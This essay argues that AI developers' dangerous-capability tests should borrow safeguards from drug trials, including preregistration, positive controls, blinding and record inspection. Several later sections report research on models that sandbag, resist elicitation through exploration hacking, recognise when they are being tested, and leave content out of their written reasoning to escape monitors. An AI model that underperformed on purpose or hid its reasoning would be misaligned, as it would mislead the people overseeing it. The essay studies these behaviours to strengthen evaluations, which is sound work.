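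The primary endpoint was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent of that group) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with the models seriously hindering novices or more than doubling their chances of success.

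The interval is so wide because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, which would have given them a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. With the rates they observed, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results favoured the models. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, but the difference narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). The team also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis and label it post hoc. Because they had registered the primary endpoint, readers can distinguish the planned test from later exploration of the same data.

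The team registered the trial before it started and the analysis plan during the trial, before unblinding. They also disclosed that they had replaced one statistical test because so few people had succeeded. The other change they disclosed came after the sessions ended, when they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original because participants had received too little DNA to make more. Nobody analysing the data yet knew which group had done better, so the team could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

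The study's main analysis compared everyone as assigned, including the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. Drug statisticians like this approach because it usually shrinks a treatment's apparent benefit, which makes it harder for a sponsor to show that a drug works. But a developer trying to show that its AI gives little help benefits from the same shrinkage. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, 79.7 percent of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5 percent of those without it, a significant difference. A determined attacker would resemble these participants more than the dropouts, so a developer's plan should give both analyses equal standing.

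The models were also old by the time the paper appeared. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived only on day 28. Hong and colleagues published on February 18, 2026, almost eight months after the first session, and they cite documentation for three newer models. OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.2. A drug doesn't change while its sponsor writes up the trial, but by the time an uplift trial of this length is published, the developer will nearly always have replaced the tested model.

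A quick computer-based test may not measure the same thing as a laboratory test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory tests. A developer that ran two kinds of test and chose between them afterwards could report whichever showed less uplift, so it has to name the main test in its plan beforehand.

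### Who has to prove what

A test plan can be registered in advance and still be badly designed. Most statistical conventions are meant to prevent false claims that something works, so a developer that uses them unchanged makes it harder to show that its model is dangerous.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose reversing the usual practice by guarding more against missed dangers than against false alarms, because a missed danger does more harm. They measure uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. Researchers would first choose the smallest uplift that matters for safety, such as five, and then recruit enough people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it. Of the nine earlier studies they list, four gave no sample size.

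Detecting smaller effects takes far more people. Hong and colleagues had about 76 people in each group. By the usual formula, they would have needed roughly 440 in each to detect a doubling from their base rate of 6.6 percent with 95 percent power and a one-sided test.

If the result isn't significant, Vaccaro and colleagues want an equivalence test instead of a report of "no significant difference". The whole confidence interval must lie within limits set in advance, as in tests of reformulated tablets. For a dangerous capability, only the upper limit matters. Hong and colleagues' interval ends at 2.62, so their trial would rule out a fivefold uplift but not a doubling. Because they set no limit beforehand, anyone who picks one now can choose whether the trial passes or fails.

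Amazon's uplift study illustrates how much the decision rule matters. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some had the model from the start, some used it to improve a plan they had already written, and some worked without it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The team found material uplift for radiological weapons, using criteria it had fixed beforehand. Amazon then added safeguards and retested, and the model no longer exceeded the limits.

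Prespecification worked as intended here, but the rule set a high bar for finding danger. An improvement counted only if it covered at least a tenth of the scale and was statistically significant, for both new plans and revised ones. The team also applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the significance threshold for each comparison stricter as the number of comparisons grows. If the two tests were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, both would detect it only 64 percent of the time. Under this rule, a model that was very good at writing new attack plans but no help in revising them would not count as dangerous.

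Vaccaro and colleagues recommend lenient corrections for this reason, and they ask researchers to report the uncorrected figures as well. By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, ten times stricter than usual. That is reasonable for a company claiming that AI makes its customers more productive, but it would help a developer hoping to report no uplift, because a real effect would be easier to miss. The guidelines' advice on registration is more useful. They suggest that an independent party confirm that the plan was complete and dated before data collection began.

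The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws a conclusion that its comparison could not support. Beam's developer asked twenty novices to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using a rival model, Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not significant, and one participant was an extreme outlier. The developer concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. But the trial as described had no group working without AI, so it could at most have shown which model helped more, and both might have helped a great deal. If the developer had first written down its estimand (the exact quantity the trial was meant to estimate), it would probably have noticed the missing group.

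### Where a fixed plan gets in the way

Most tests for dangerous capabilities have no human participants. A team tries to get a model to do something and adjusts its methods along the way. Suppose the testers planned to use one prompt, then discovered in the second week that the model does far better if it can keep notes between attempts. A drug statistician would tell them to finish the test as planned and try the new idea in a separate one. If they followed that advice and reported only the planned result, they would publish a figure for the model's ability that they knew was too low.

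The difference comes from what drug trials and capability tests measure. A drug trial estimates the average effect of a fixed treatment, and searching through the data for a better number makes the estimate less accurate. A capability test is meant to find the most that anyone could get out of the model, and each score sets only a minimum. Trying another method can raise that minimum but can't lower it, because a second prompt that fails doesn't undo the first one's success.

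Drug regulators already make a similar distinction between benefit and harm. A sponsor may not claim a benefit on an outcome it picked after seeing the results, but doctors report side effects whether or not anyone predicted them. One of the later trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list tested intensive blood-sugar lowering in people with diabetes. It showed no significant effect on its primary outcome, a combination of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. But more patients died under intensive treatment, and the investigators rightly stopped that part of the trial early, even though total mortality was not the primary outcome.

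### A rule that works in one direction

The developer should therefore commit itself to everything that could make the result look too safe, and remain free to do anything that might reveal more capability. Before testing, it fixes five things:

- The minimum effort, including staff time, attempts, tokens and the removal of refusals.
- The task set, with the only reasons for which a tester may drop a task.
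- The pass mark, so that nobody can reword a threshold after seeing how close the model came.
- The stopping rule. Testers may stop early if the model passes the mark, but not because it keeps failing.
- The duty to report every run, including pilots and abandoned attempts.

Testers may then search for as long as they like. Their findings can raise the estimate of the model's capability but not lower it. If the model does worse after they change the prompt, they keep the earlier score.

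The developer should report the planned result and the best result separately. The planned result comes from a known amount of effort, so a reader can compare it with the previous model's result on the same test. The best result is a better guide to the danger, but it also depends on how lucky and persistent the testers were.

Hong and colleagues gave participants new models during the trial. Guidelines for randomised trials advise researchers to keep to one version, which makes it clearer what caused the result. But for anyone worried about misuse, withholding a better model for that reason would have been the wrong choice.

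### False alarms and other costs

Testers who can search without limit will sometimes find capabilities that the model doesn't have. If 200 prompts each gave a model a 50 percent chance of answering any question correctly on a 100-question test, the best prompt would probably score about 64 by luck alone. Uplift trials have the same problem if researchers keep looking at new subgroups. When nobody in the control group succeeds, a single lucky success in the AI group makes the uplift ratio infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of an entirely new capability.

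The remedy for a score inflated by luck is to rerun the winning method on fresh questions or with new participants. The new score replaces the old one, even if it's lower. This is an exception to the one-way rule, and the developer has to fix the size of the rerun in advance. Otherwise it could repeat an alarming test on a small scale until the effect disappeared. Until the rerun is complete, the developer should treat the alarm as real.

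Unlike a high score on a multiple-choice test, a record of M working through every step of an attack shows that M can do it at least some of the time. Ten later failures would only suggest that it does so rarely. The testers should discard such a success only if something other than M's ability explains it, such as an answer in a file that M could read or a tester's hints that supplied the difficult step. A fault in the test doesn't always disqualify a result. The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test had a setup error, but the models still had to do original security research to get through the network. Someone outside the developer should make these decisions, because the developer gains whenever a success is discarded.

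Extra search can also produce successes that no real attacker could afford. Whoever sets the threshold has to limit how much money and skill an attacker is assumed to have. Testers should record what each success cost and report even those that exceed the limit, since costs fall quickly.

A more serious difficulty is that developers may not use their freedom to search further. If further search can only hurt the developer, a rational developer does the minimum. That is a good reason to set the minimum high and to let outsiders do some of the searching. A regulator could also reward extra searching, for instance by allowing a longer interval before the next full assessment.

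### Cheap experiments and secret pilots

Even a well-designed plan may not bind a developer who can run the test repeatedly before registering it. A drug sponsor can't quietly run a clinical trial 50 times and register the version that worked, because each trial costs millions of dollars. AI developers can come much closer to doing this. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra in the Zero Energy test cost $168, so 300 attempts at that price would cost about $50,000. The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute.

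Vaccaro, whose paper appeared in June 2026, replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because expense used to limit how many variations a researcher could try. She points out that reviews of existing medical studies are also inexpensive to redo, and that researchers now widely use a public registry for them. To show how much freedom AI researchers have, she tested whether models are subject to anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. She varied the model, the prompt, the way of presenting the number, the question and other details, producing 2,430 combinations, all of them defensible designs. Depending on the combination, the models showed a stronger effect than people do, no effect or the opposite effect.

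Her experiments concern how models behave, not whether they are dangerous, but a developer has the same freedom in choosing how to test for a dangerous capability. With 2,430 reasonable ways to test M, the developer could find one in which M fails every time.

The other objection is that a developer could run all its experiments in secret and then register a plan for tests it already knows M will fail. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether the results influenced the plan. They also have to attest that data collection hasn't begun. She concedes that dishonest researchers can still lie, but thinks a dated record, along with raw outputs, makes lying riskier. An academic who lies mainly risks their reputation, and a developer with a major release at stake may be more willing to take that risk.

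There are better defences against hidden pilot runs in AI testing than in drug trials. The developer's servers keep records of computing jobs, which an outsider with access could compare with the list of reported runs. The duty to report every run covers pilots, so hiding a successful one would clearly break the rules rather than just be a questionable research practice. An outside body could also choose some of the tasks after the developer submits its plan, so the developer could not have used a pilot to tune the test to them.

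Vaccaro also considers the worry that registration discourages unexpected discoveries. She answers that researchers can report any surprise if they label it exploratory. Under the one-way rule, a surprising success also counts towards the verdict. For projects that have to adapt, Vaccaro suggests a staged plan, in which researchers state in advance how early results will change the next step. For example, M's testers could say that they will double the token allowance and start again if M uses it up in more than a tenth of attempts.

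Publishing a weapons test plan in a public registry would be unwise. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to hold such plans securely and have independent experts review them before testing starts. The developer could still publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, which would let anyone check later whether the plan had changed.

### A plan for model M

M's developer could have lodged the following plan with an outside body before the first attempt. The numbers are illustrative.

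1. The claim. M cannot complete any of 30 specified cyberattack tasks. The plan identifies M by the hash of its weights and lists its tools and surrounding software. The testers use a version without refusal training and switch off all filters.
2. The measure. The result is the number of tasks that M completes at least once, using the best method found.
3. The tasks. The developer supplies 20 and the outside body adds 10 after receiving this plan. A tester may drop a task only if the outside body agrees that it has no solution.
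4. Minimum effort. Three testers spend four weeks improving M's performance on separate practice tasks. M then makes 10 attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt.
5. Failed runs. If M refuses or a tool breaks, the testers fix the cause and repeat the attempt. If M runs out of tokens, the attempt counts as a failure, and they report how often this happened.
6. Pass mark. One success on any task means that the developer must carry out a full assessment before release.
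7. Stopping. The testers may stop after a confirmed success. Otherwise they complete all 300 valid attempts.
8. Reporting. The developer lists every run of M on these tasks or earlier versions of them, including pilots and runs by other teams.
9. Further search. Anyone may try other methods afterwards, and a success counts in the same way as a planned one.
10. Disputed successes. The outside body decides whether a leaked answer, human help or a fault in the test explains the success.
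11. Changes. The developer may increase the effort at any time, with a dated note. It needs the outside body's consent to reduce the effort or change the pass mark.

Suppose M fails all 300 planned attempts. A week later, a tester lets M keep notes between attempts, and it completes task 17. The planned result is still zero tasks out of 30, but the best result is now one, so the developer has to begin a full assessment. If M then fails task 17 ten more times with the same notes, the developer can report that the attack rarely works, but no longer that M can't carry it out.

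## Showing that the test would have found the danger

M's 300 failures are evidence of inability only to the extent that a capable model would have succeeded in the same test. If a misconfigured firewall had blocked every attack in the test network, even an expert hacker would have scored zero, and the developer would have learned nothing from the failures even if it had followed its plan exactly. Drug regulators faced this problem in trials where the sponsor hopes to find no difference, so they ask the sponsor to say how large a harm the trial should exclude and to show that the trial could have detected a harm of that size.

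### When two drugs come out the same

Giving patients a placebo is often unethical when a good treatment exists. The sponsor then runs a non-inferiority trial, which compares the new drug with the established one to show that the new one isn't much worse. If patients do equally well on both, either both drugs worked or neither did, and the comparison alone can't show which. This is a real concern for antidepressants, since only about half of their trials in the FDA's files were positive.

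The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines, dealt with this in E10, its 2000 guideline on control groups. E10 uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one, a definition quoted by EFSPI (2024), a federation of European drug-industry statisticians. A sponsor can demonstrate assay sensitivity by adding a placebo group. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was evidently able to detect a working drug. Without a placebo group, the sponsor has to argue that the established drug reliably beat placebo in earlier trials, and that the new trial resembled them and was run as carefully.

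An AI developer makes the same argument from history when it points out that its test revealed a dangerous ability in an earlier model. The argument is weaker than a demonstration within the trial, because the new model may refuse in different ways, need different tools or run out of tokens sooner.

### The heart-rhythm study and its positive control

Some drugs slow the heart's electrical recovery after each beat. This appears on an electrocardiogram as a longer QT interval, and in a few patients it leads to torsade de pointes, an abnormal rhythm that can kill. Most trials are too small to detect this rhythm, so sponsors measure the QT interval instead, in a study that follows ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), known as E14.

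Healthy volunteers take the new drug, a placebo or a positive control, which is a treatment already known to lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds. The interval shifts with posture, meals and the time of day, so researchers record several electrocardiograms before and during treatment. If it is safe, they also test the drug at several times the highest exposure expected in patients. They compare drug and placebo at each time point and take the largest average difference. The study is negative if the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval for that difference is below 10 milliseconds. Drugs that lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause the rhythm, and a negative result gives reasonable assurance that the drug's true average effect is no more than about 5 milliseconds.

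The study must also detect the positive control's effect. Under ICH's *E14 Questions and Answers* (2012), a sponsor has to establish this ability, called assay sensitivity, before regulators accept a negative result. If staff read the tracings so carelessly that they miss the control's 5-millisecond effect, the sponsor can't rely on a reassuring result for its own drug.

The control's effect has to be about as small as the smallest effect that worries regulators. Even a sloppy study would detect a drug that lengthened the interval by 50 milliseconds, so detecting it would be little evidence that the study could detect a lengthening of 5 milliseconds.

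Under the FDA's current questions and answers on E14, a sponsor may not need a separate positive control if it has measured the drug's effect at a high enough multiple of the normal exposure. The nearest equivalent in AI is to give M far more tokens, attempts and expert help than any attacker could afford. This is good practice, but M's developer would still need a control. A high dose is informative because a drug's effect rises with its concentration, whereas extra tokens won't help a model that is refusing or one whose network scanner is broken.

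### The 2008 rule for diabetes drugs

The heart-rhythm study measures a warning sign, but for diabetes drugs the FDA set a limit on the harm itself. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, and found that the odds of a heart attack were about 43 percent higher in patients who took it. The FDA had approved the drug because it lowered blood sugar, but its trials were too small or too short to settle whether it damaged the heart.

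In December 2008 the FDA told sponsors of new diabetes drugs to count heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and to calculate the ratio of the risk with the new drug to the risk without it. The upper end of the ratio's 95 percent confidence interval had to be below 1.8 before approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the sponsor generally had to run another trial after approval to show that the upper end was below 1.3.

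As with reformulated tablets, the limits applied to the upper end of the confidence interval, so a harmless drug could fail for lack of data. By the usual formula, a trial of a drug with no effect on the heart needs about 120 heart attacks, strokes and deaths in total to have a 90 percent chance of getting the upper end below 1.8, and about 610 to have the same chance of getting it below 1.3.

Sponsors responded with trials that each enrolled thousands of patients. The saxagliptin trial enrolled 16,492 people and found a risk ratio of 1.00, with a confidence interval up to 1.12. It also found 27 percent more hospital admissions for heart failure, which was not part of the main endpoint, so a drug can comfortably pass a test for one harm while causing a related one. Other drugs did better than the rule required. For example, empagliflozin reduced the combined risk by 14 percent.

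None of these trials showed that a new drug raised the combined risk of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death. In 2020 the FDA withdrew the rule and proposed to require instead a minimum amount of patient experience, including patients with heart and kidney disease. It could relax the requirement because a dozen years of results suggested that the next drug was less likely to carry a large hidden risk. AI regulators can't rely on past results in this way, because one model's clean result is weak evidence about the next model.

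### What M's 300 failures exclude

The same reasoning applies to M. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1 percent, this is just under 5 percent, so the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that M succeeds on no more than about 1 percent of attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same calculation to get 299 clean trials for a 1 percent rate. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly the same upper limit.

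But M made 10 attempts at each of 30 tasks. If M can't exploit some piece of software, it will fail all ten times for the same reason, and the last nine failures add little information. If we count tasks instead of attempts, (1 − *p*) to the power of 30 equals 5 percent when *p* is 9.5 percent, so M might be able to do nearly a tenth of all attacks like these. That figure assumes the 30 tasks are a random sample of the attacks people worry about, although testers tend to choose tasks they can build and score. It also assumes ten attempts are enough to reveal a task M can do. If M succeeds at some task 5 percent of the time, it will fail all ten attempts about 60 percent of the time.

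Suppose the testers run a positive control, a model known to be able to do such tasks, and record only 60 percent of the successes they should. Crashed tools, refusals or a faulty scoring program account for the rest. If M loses successes at the same rate, the 1 percent bound rises to about 1.7 percent (1 divided by 0.6), and the bound for tasks rises from 9.5 to about 16 percent. These figures assume that the 60 percent is exact. If the testers estimated it from 6 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 30 percent, which would raise the 1 percent bound to about 3.3 percent.

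The correction also assumes that the method misses each success independently. It may instead find every success in 60 percent of capable models and none in the other 40 percent, because those models hide the ability. All of M's failures could then have one cause, and the number of attempts would no longer give any upper bound. Someone who gave M a 50 percent chance of having the ability before the test should lower that to about 29 percent afterward. Another 3,000 failures with the same method would not lower it further.

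A valid upper bound of 1 percent on an attacker's success rate per try may still be too high. An attacker who succeeds at that rate has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries. If failing takes little time or money and alerts nobody, whoever sets the limit has to consider the chance of success across all the attacker's tries. Keeping the chance of any success in 1,000 tries below 5 percent would require a success rate under about 0.005 percent per try, and the developer would need roughly 58,000 independent failures to demonstrate it.

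### Why more attempts don't solve the problem

In a paper on red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, Kaur calculates how far a clean result should change someone's beliefs. If a reader is unsure whether M's success rate is 1 percent or 0.5 percent, then by Kaur's formula 300 failures cut the odds in favour of the higher rate to about a fifth of what they were. If the two rates are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the same 300 failures reduce the odds by only 14 percent. If they are about 1 in 100,000 and half that, even 100,000 clean attempts would not halve the odds. Kaur concludes that developers should stop building ever larger benchmarks for the rarest harms and look for other kinds of evidence.

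Testing for common harms takes fewer prompts. For a harm that occurs at a rate of 1 percent, 458 prompts with no harmful response are enough to reduce the odds of such a harm by a factor of ten. Kaur defends benchmarks against critics who dismiss them altogether.

A better method can achieve more than extra attempts. If a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models but only 10 percent of safe ones, then by Kaur's arithmetic one failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark that would catch a harm once in 1,000 tries. If the campaign would succeed against 90 percent of both safe and dangerous models, its failure would provide no evidence. Developers who report only an attack success rate therefore omit the comparison needed to interpret a failed attack. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and measuring real ones would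 require models known to be dangerous, or known to have an ability that testers can look for.

### Planting an ability for the testers to find

The simplest positive control is a human expert or a stronger model that attempts M's tasks in the same environment. If it succeeds, the tasks can be solved and the tools work. GPT-6 Astra later served as this control for GPT-5.6 Sol in the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test, where its success showed that the network could be broken into. But Astra broke in on every completed run, so it resembles the 50-millisecond drug. Its success doesn't show that the testers would have noticed a model that could only just manage the attack, or that they had got the best out of Sol.

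Researchers have built more demanding controls by hiding an ability on purpose. They measure how well a model does a task, then train a copy to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Testers without the password try to restore the original score. If the original model scored 80 and the copy scored 20, testers who raise the copy's score to 65 have recovered three-quarters of what was hidden.

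In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to fully recover the hidden ability. Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made the ability harder to recover in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Clever prompting still restored it on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on their more resistant models. Prompting failed, and so did steering (adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs). A tester who had tried only prompting would have wrongly reported that these models lacked the ability.

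*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which the AI Security Institute published in December 2025, came closer to a blinded trial. Sandbagging means deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify which ones but could not do so reliably. Some of the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model so well that the second team could not detect the sandbagging from their answers. Yet training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models to full performance. Because the same training sometimes improved the honest models as well, a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a limited problem for someone checking a capability report, because the report mainly has to establish what the model can do, and only secondarily whether it was sandbagging.

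Two papers from 2026 show the limits of training as a remedy. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* covers the case where nobody has perfect demonstrations, which is likely at the frontier. Training the model to imitate mediocre demonstrations and then rewarding good answers reliably restored performance, but neither step did so alone. The method also depended on the model being unable to tell training from real use. In *Exploration Hacking*, researchers trained models to avoid trying the behaviour that a reward would have strengthened. These models resisted attempts to restore their performance on biosecurity and AI research tasks through reinforcement learning, while still doing well on related tasks.

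These results are better evidence about methods than about any particular model. An ability that researchers suppress with a little extra training may be easier to recover than one that a model conceals for reasons of its own, or one that requires tools nobody has found yet. A test must recover suppressed abilities before it can be trusted, but doing so doesn't prove that it would find the other kinds.

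M's developer could still learn a good deal from a planted control. An outside body could fine-tune some copies of M to hide an ordinary programming skill that M is known to have, then mix them with untouched copies. Without knowing which copies were which, the testers would use the same methods as in the cyberattack test, for the same four weeks. If they failed to recover the programming skill, M's zero on the cyberattack test would be very little evidence that M lacks the dangerous capability. Fine-tuning the copies requires deeper access than most outside evaluators get, as the next section explains.

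### Running out of hard tasks

A rule-out test also needs tasks at the difficulty where the danger begins, and developers and evaluators are running short of them. METR also rates models by time horizon, but uses the length of tasks that a model completes 50 percent of the time instead of 80 percent. Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model had solved nearly every task in the set. If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, the best estimate would be far below it, but under a rule like E14's the developer could not claim that the model was below it, because the interval extends past 40 hours.

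METR has since expanded its task set to include much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from the larger set in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But for the new set, METR has mostly estimated how long the tasks take people instead of measuring it.

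*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in those times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would move a model's rating by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR's evidence is therefore much better for measuring how fast models improve than for judging whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

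Judgement is even harder to test. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own staff grade the designs. The staff found none good enough to use, though they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are hard to study and especially hard to quantify. Yet a threshold for replacing a company's research staff depends heavily on this kind of judgement, so a developer's claim to be below it relies on the thinnest part of the evidence.

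Tests can also make models look more capable than they are in daily work. Faisal cites a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data from Google and OpenAI. At an 80 percent success rate, models could handle real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. This gap complicates forecasting, but it doesn't justify a developer discounting a high score, because an attacker can choose tasks that suit the model.

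### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a drug, a model may recognise or suspect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. If it also has a reason to look weak, it can fail on purpose, and every attempt may fail for the same reason. Kaur allows for this case and notes that once a model follows a single strategy for tests, collecting different kinds of test results adds little.

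The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Anthropic found in November that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and said that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also reports that the model showed more signs of test awareness than its predecessor.

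These figures come mostly from tests of whether a model behaves well, and a model that suspects its conduct is being tested will not necessarily do worse at a hacking task. A model could also reach 96 percent by suspecting a test in nearly every conversation, including those with real customers, so the figure does not show how well it can tell tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) measured that ability by mixing test transcripts with real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92. The models in that paper are now well over a year old, and a capability report would need the same measurement for the model it covers.

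The usual evidence of whether a model suspects it is being tested, its written reasoning, is also becoming less reliable. The AI Security Institute tested how much models can work out without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes or less. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models do this without instructions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that some properties that make models easy to monitor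 are weakening faster than they expected. If a transcript doesn't mention a test, that is therefore weaker evidence that the model didn't suspect one than it was a year ago.

### What blinding can do

Blinding in a drug trial stops the expectations of patients and staff from biasing the results. In a test of M, the staff are easy to blind, much easier than M itself. They can grade transcripts without knowing which model produced them and work on planted copies without knowing what is hidden.

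Testers can at least remove the obvious clues. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to make tool responses and data realistic, since inconsistencies can reveal a test. For example, a model could easily guess that a company with three employees and no old emails is simulated. Testers can also vary the clues deliberately, for instance by running M's 30 tasks once in a bare environment that looks like an exam and once in a copy of a real network, with the same difficulty and token allowance. If M did better in the second, they would know that the setting affected its score and should report the higher score. Two zeros would be harder to interpret, because M might lack the ability or might have recognized both settings as tests.

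Testers with access to M's internals can also try to suppress whatever activity accompanies its suspicion. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. That experiment measured conduct, and it's unclear whether the same adjustment would leave a model's hacking skill intact. If it damaged the skill, a low score would again be uninformative, so the testers would need to run a positive control under the same adjustment.

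Testers can't remove every clue that M is being tested. They can't let M attack a real hospital, and a request to plan an attack is unusual enough to suggest a test wherever it appears. Published descriptions of tests also end up in the training data of later models. Drug researchers sometimes check their blinding by asking patients to guess which treatment they had, and they can respond to a poor result by, for example, matching the taste of the tablets. AI testers can also measure whether blinding has failed, but each new model is likely to be better than the last at detecting whatever they have changed.

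Training M directly on hacking tasks avoids much of the problem, because training strengthens successful behaviour whether or not M believes it's being tested. The exploration experiments show how a model could still resist, but only by holding back consistently over a long run of training, which is harder than deliberately failing a test. If M suspects a test in every conversation and holds back each time, it will also be harmless to ordinary customers. The danger would then come from the first attacker who fine-tunes a stolen copy or convinces M that the target is real.

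## Inspecting the place where the tests were run

M's developer could report that its testers followed the plan, removed M's refusals and passed a positive control even if none of this were true. To check the report, someone has to compare it with the records that the testers and their computers made at the time. In drug trials, the FDA sends inspectors to hospitals and clinics to do this. AI developers' records are easier to search than patients' charts, but outsiders can see them only by invitation and mostly on the developer's terms.

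### How the FDA inspects a trial site

A large trial may run at dozens or hundreds of sites, each under a clinical investigator, usually a doctor. The FDA generally chooses which sites to visit after the trial has ended and the sponsor has applied for approval. *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes a tool that ranks the investigators on 23 risk attributes. These include how many patients a site enrolled, how well the drug seemed to work there, how many serious side effects or deaths it had, and whether anyone had complained. FDA staff then choose from the ranking. The FDA also receives 600 to 800 referrals a year about possible rule violations, mostly from institutional review boards.

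At the site, the inspector compares the data in the application with the source records, such as charts, laboratory reports and signed consent forms. If the application shows that a patient's blood pressure fell from 160 to 140, the chart should contain both readings on the right dates. The inspector also checks that the patient existed, met the entry criteria and got the right doses, and that the site told the sponsor about any side effects recorded in the chart. Pharmacy records help, because a site that treated 50 patients should have used about 50 patients' worth of tablets.

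Many of these records are electronic, and federal rules require an audit trail for them, which is an automatic log of who created, changed or deleted each entry and when. A change must not hide the earlier value. If a nurse corrects an entry from 160 to 150 a month later, both numbers stay in the system with a name and a date, and the inspector can ask why it was changed.

The inspector writes up the problems, and reviewers at headquarters choose one of three grades, which the FDA defines in its instructions to staff:

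- No action indicated: the inspector found nothing objectionable, or nothing serious enough to pursue.
- Voluntary action indicated: there were objectionable practices, but the agency leaves the site to correct them.
- Official action indicated: the agency's staff will recommend regulatory action.

A problem counts towards the inspection grade only if it breaks a rule or the trial's protocol. GAO gives the example of a doctor who applies a vaguely worded protocol inconsistently. The doctor may not have violated anything, although reviewers can still exclude the site's data. A vague test plan would similarly protect an AI developer from a bad grade.

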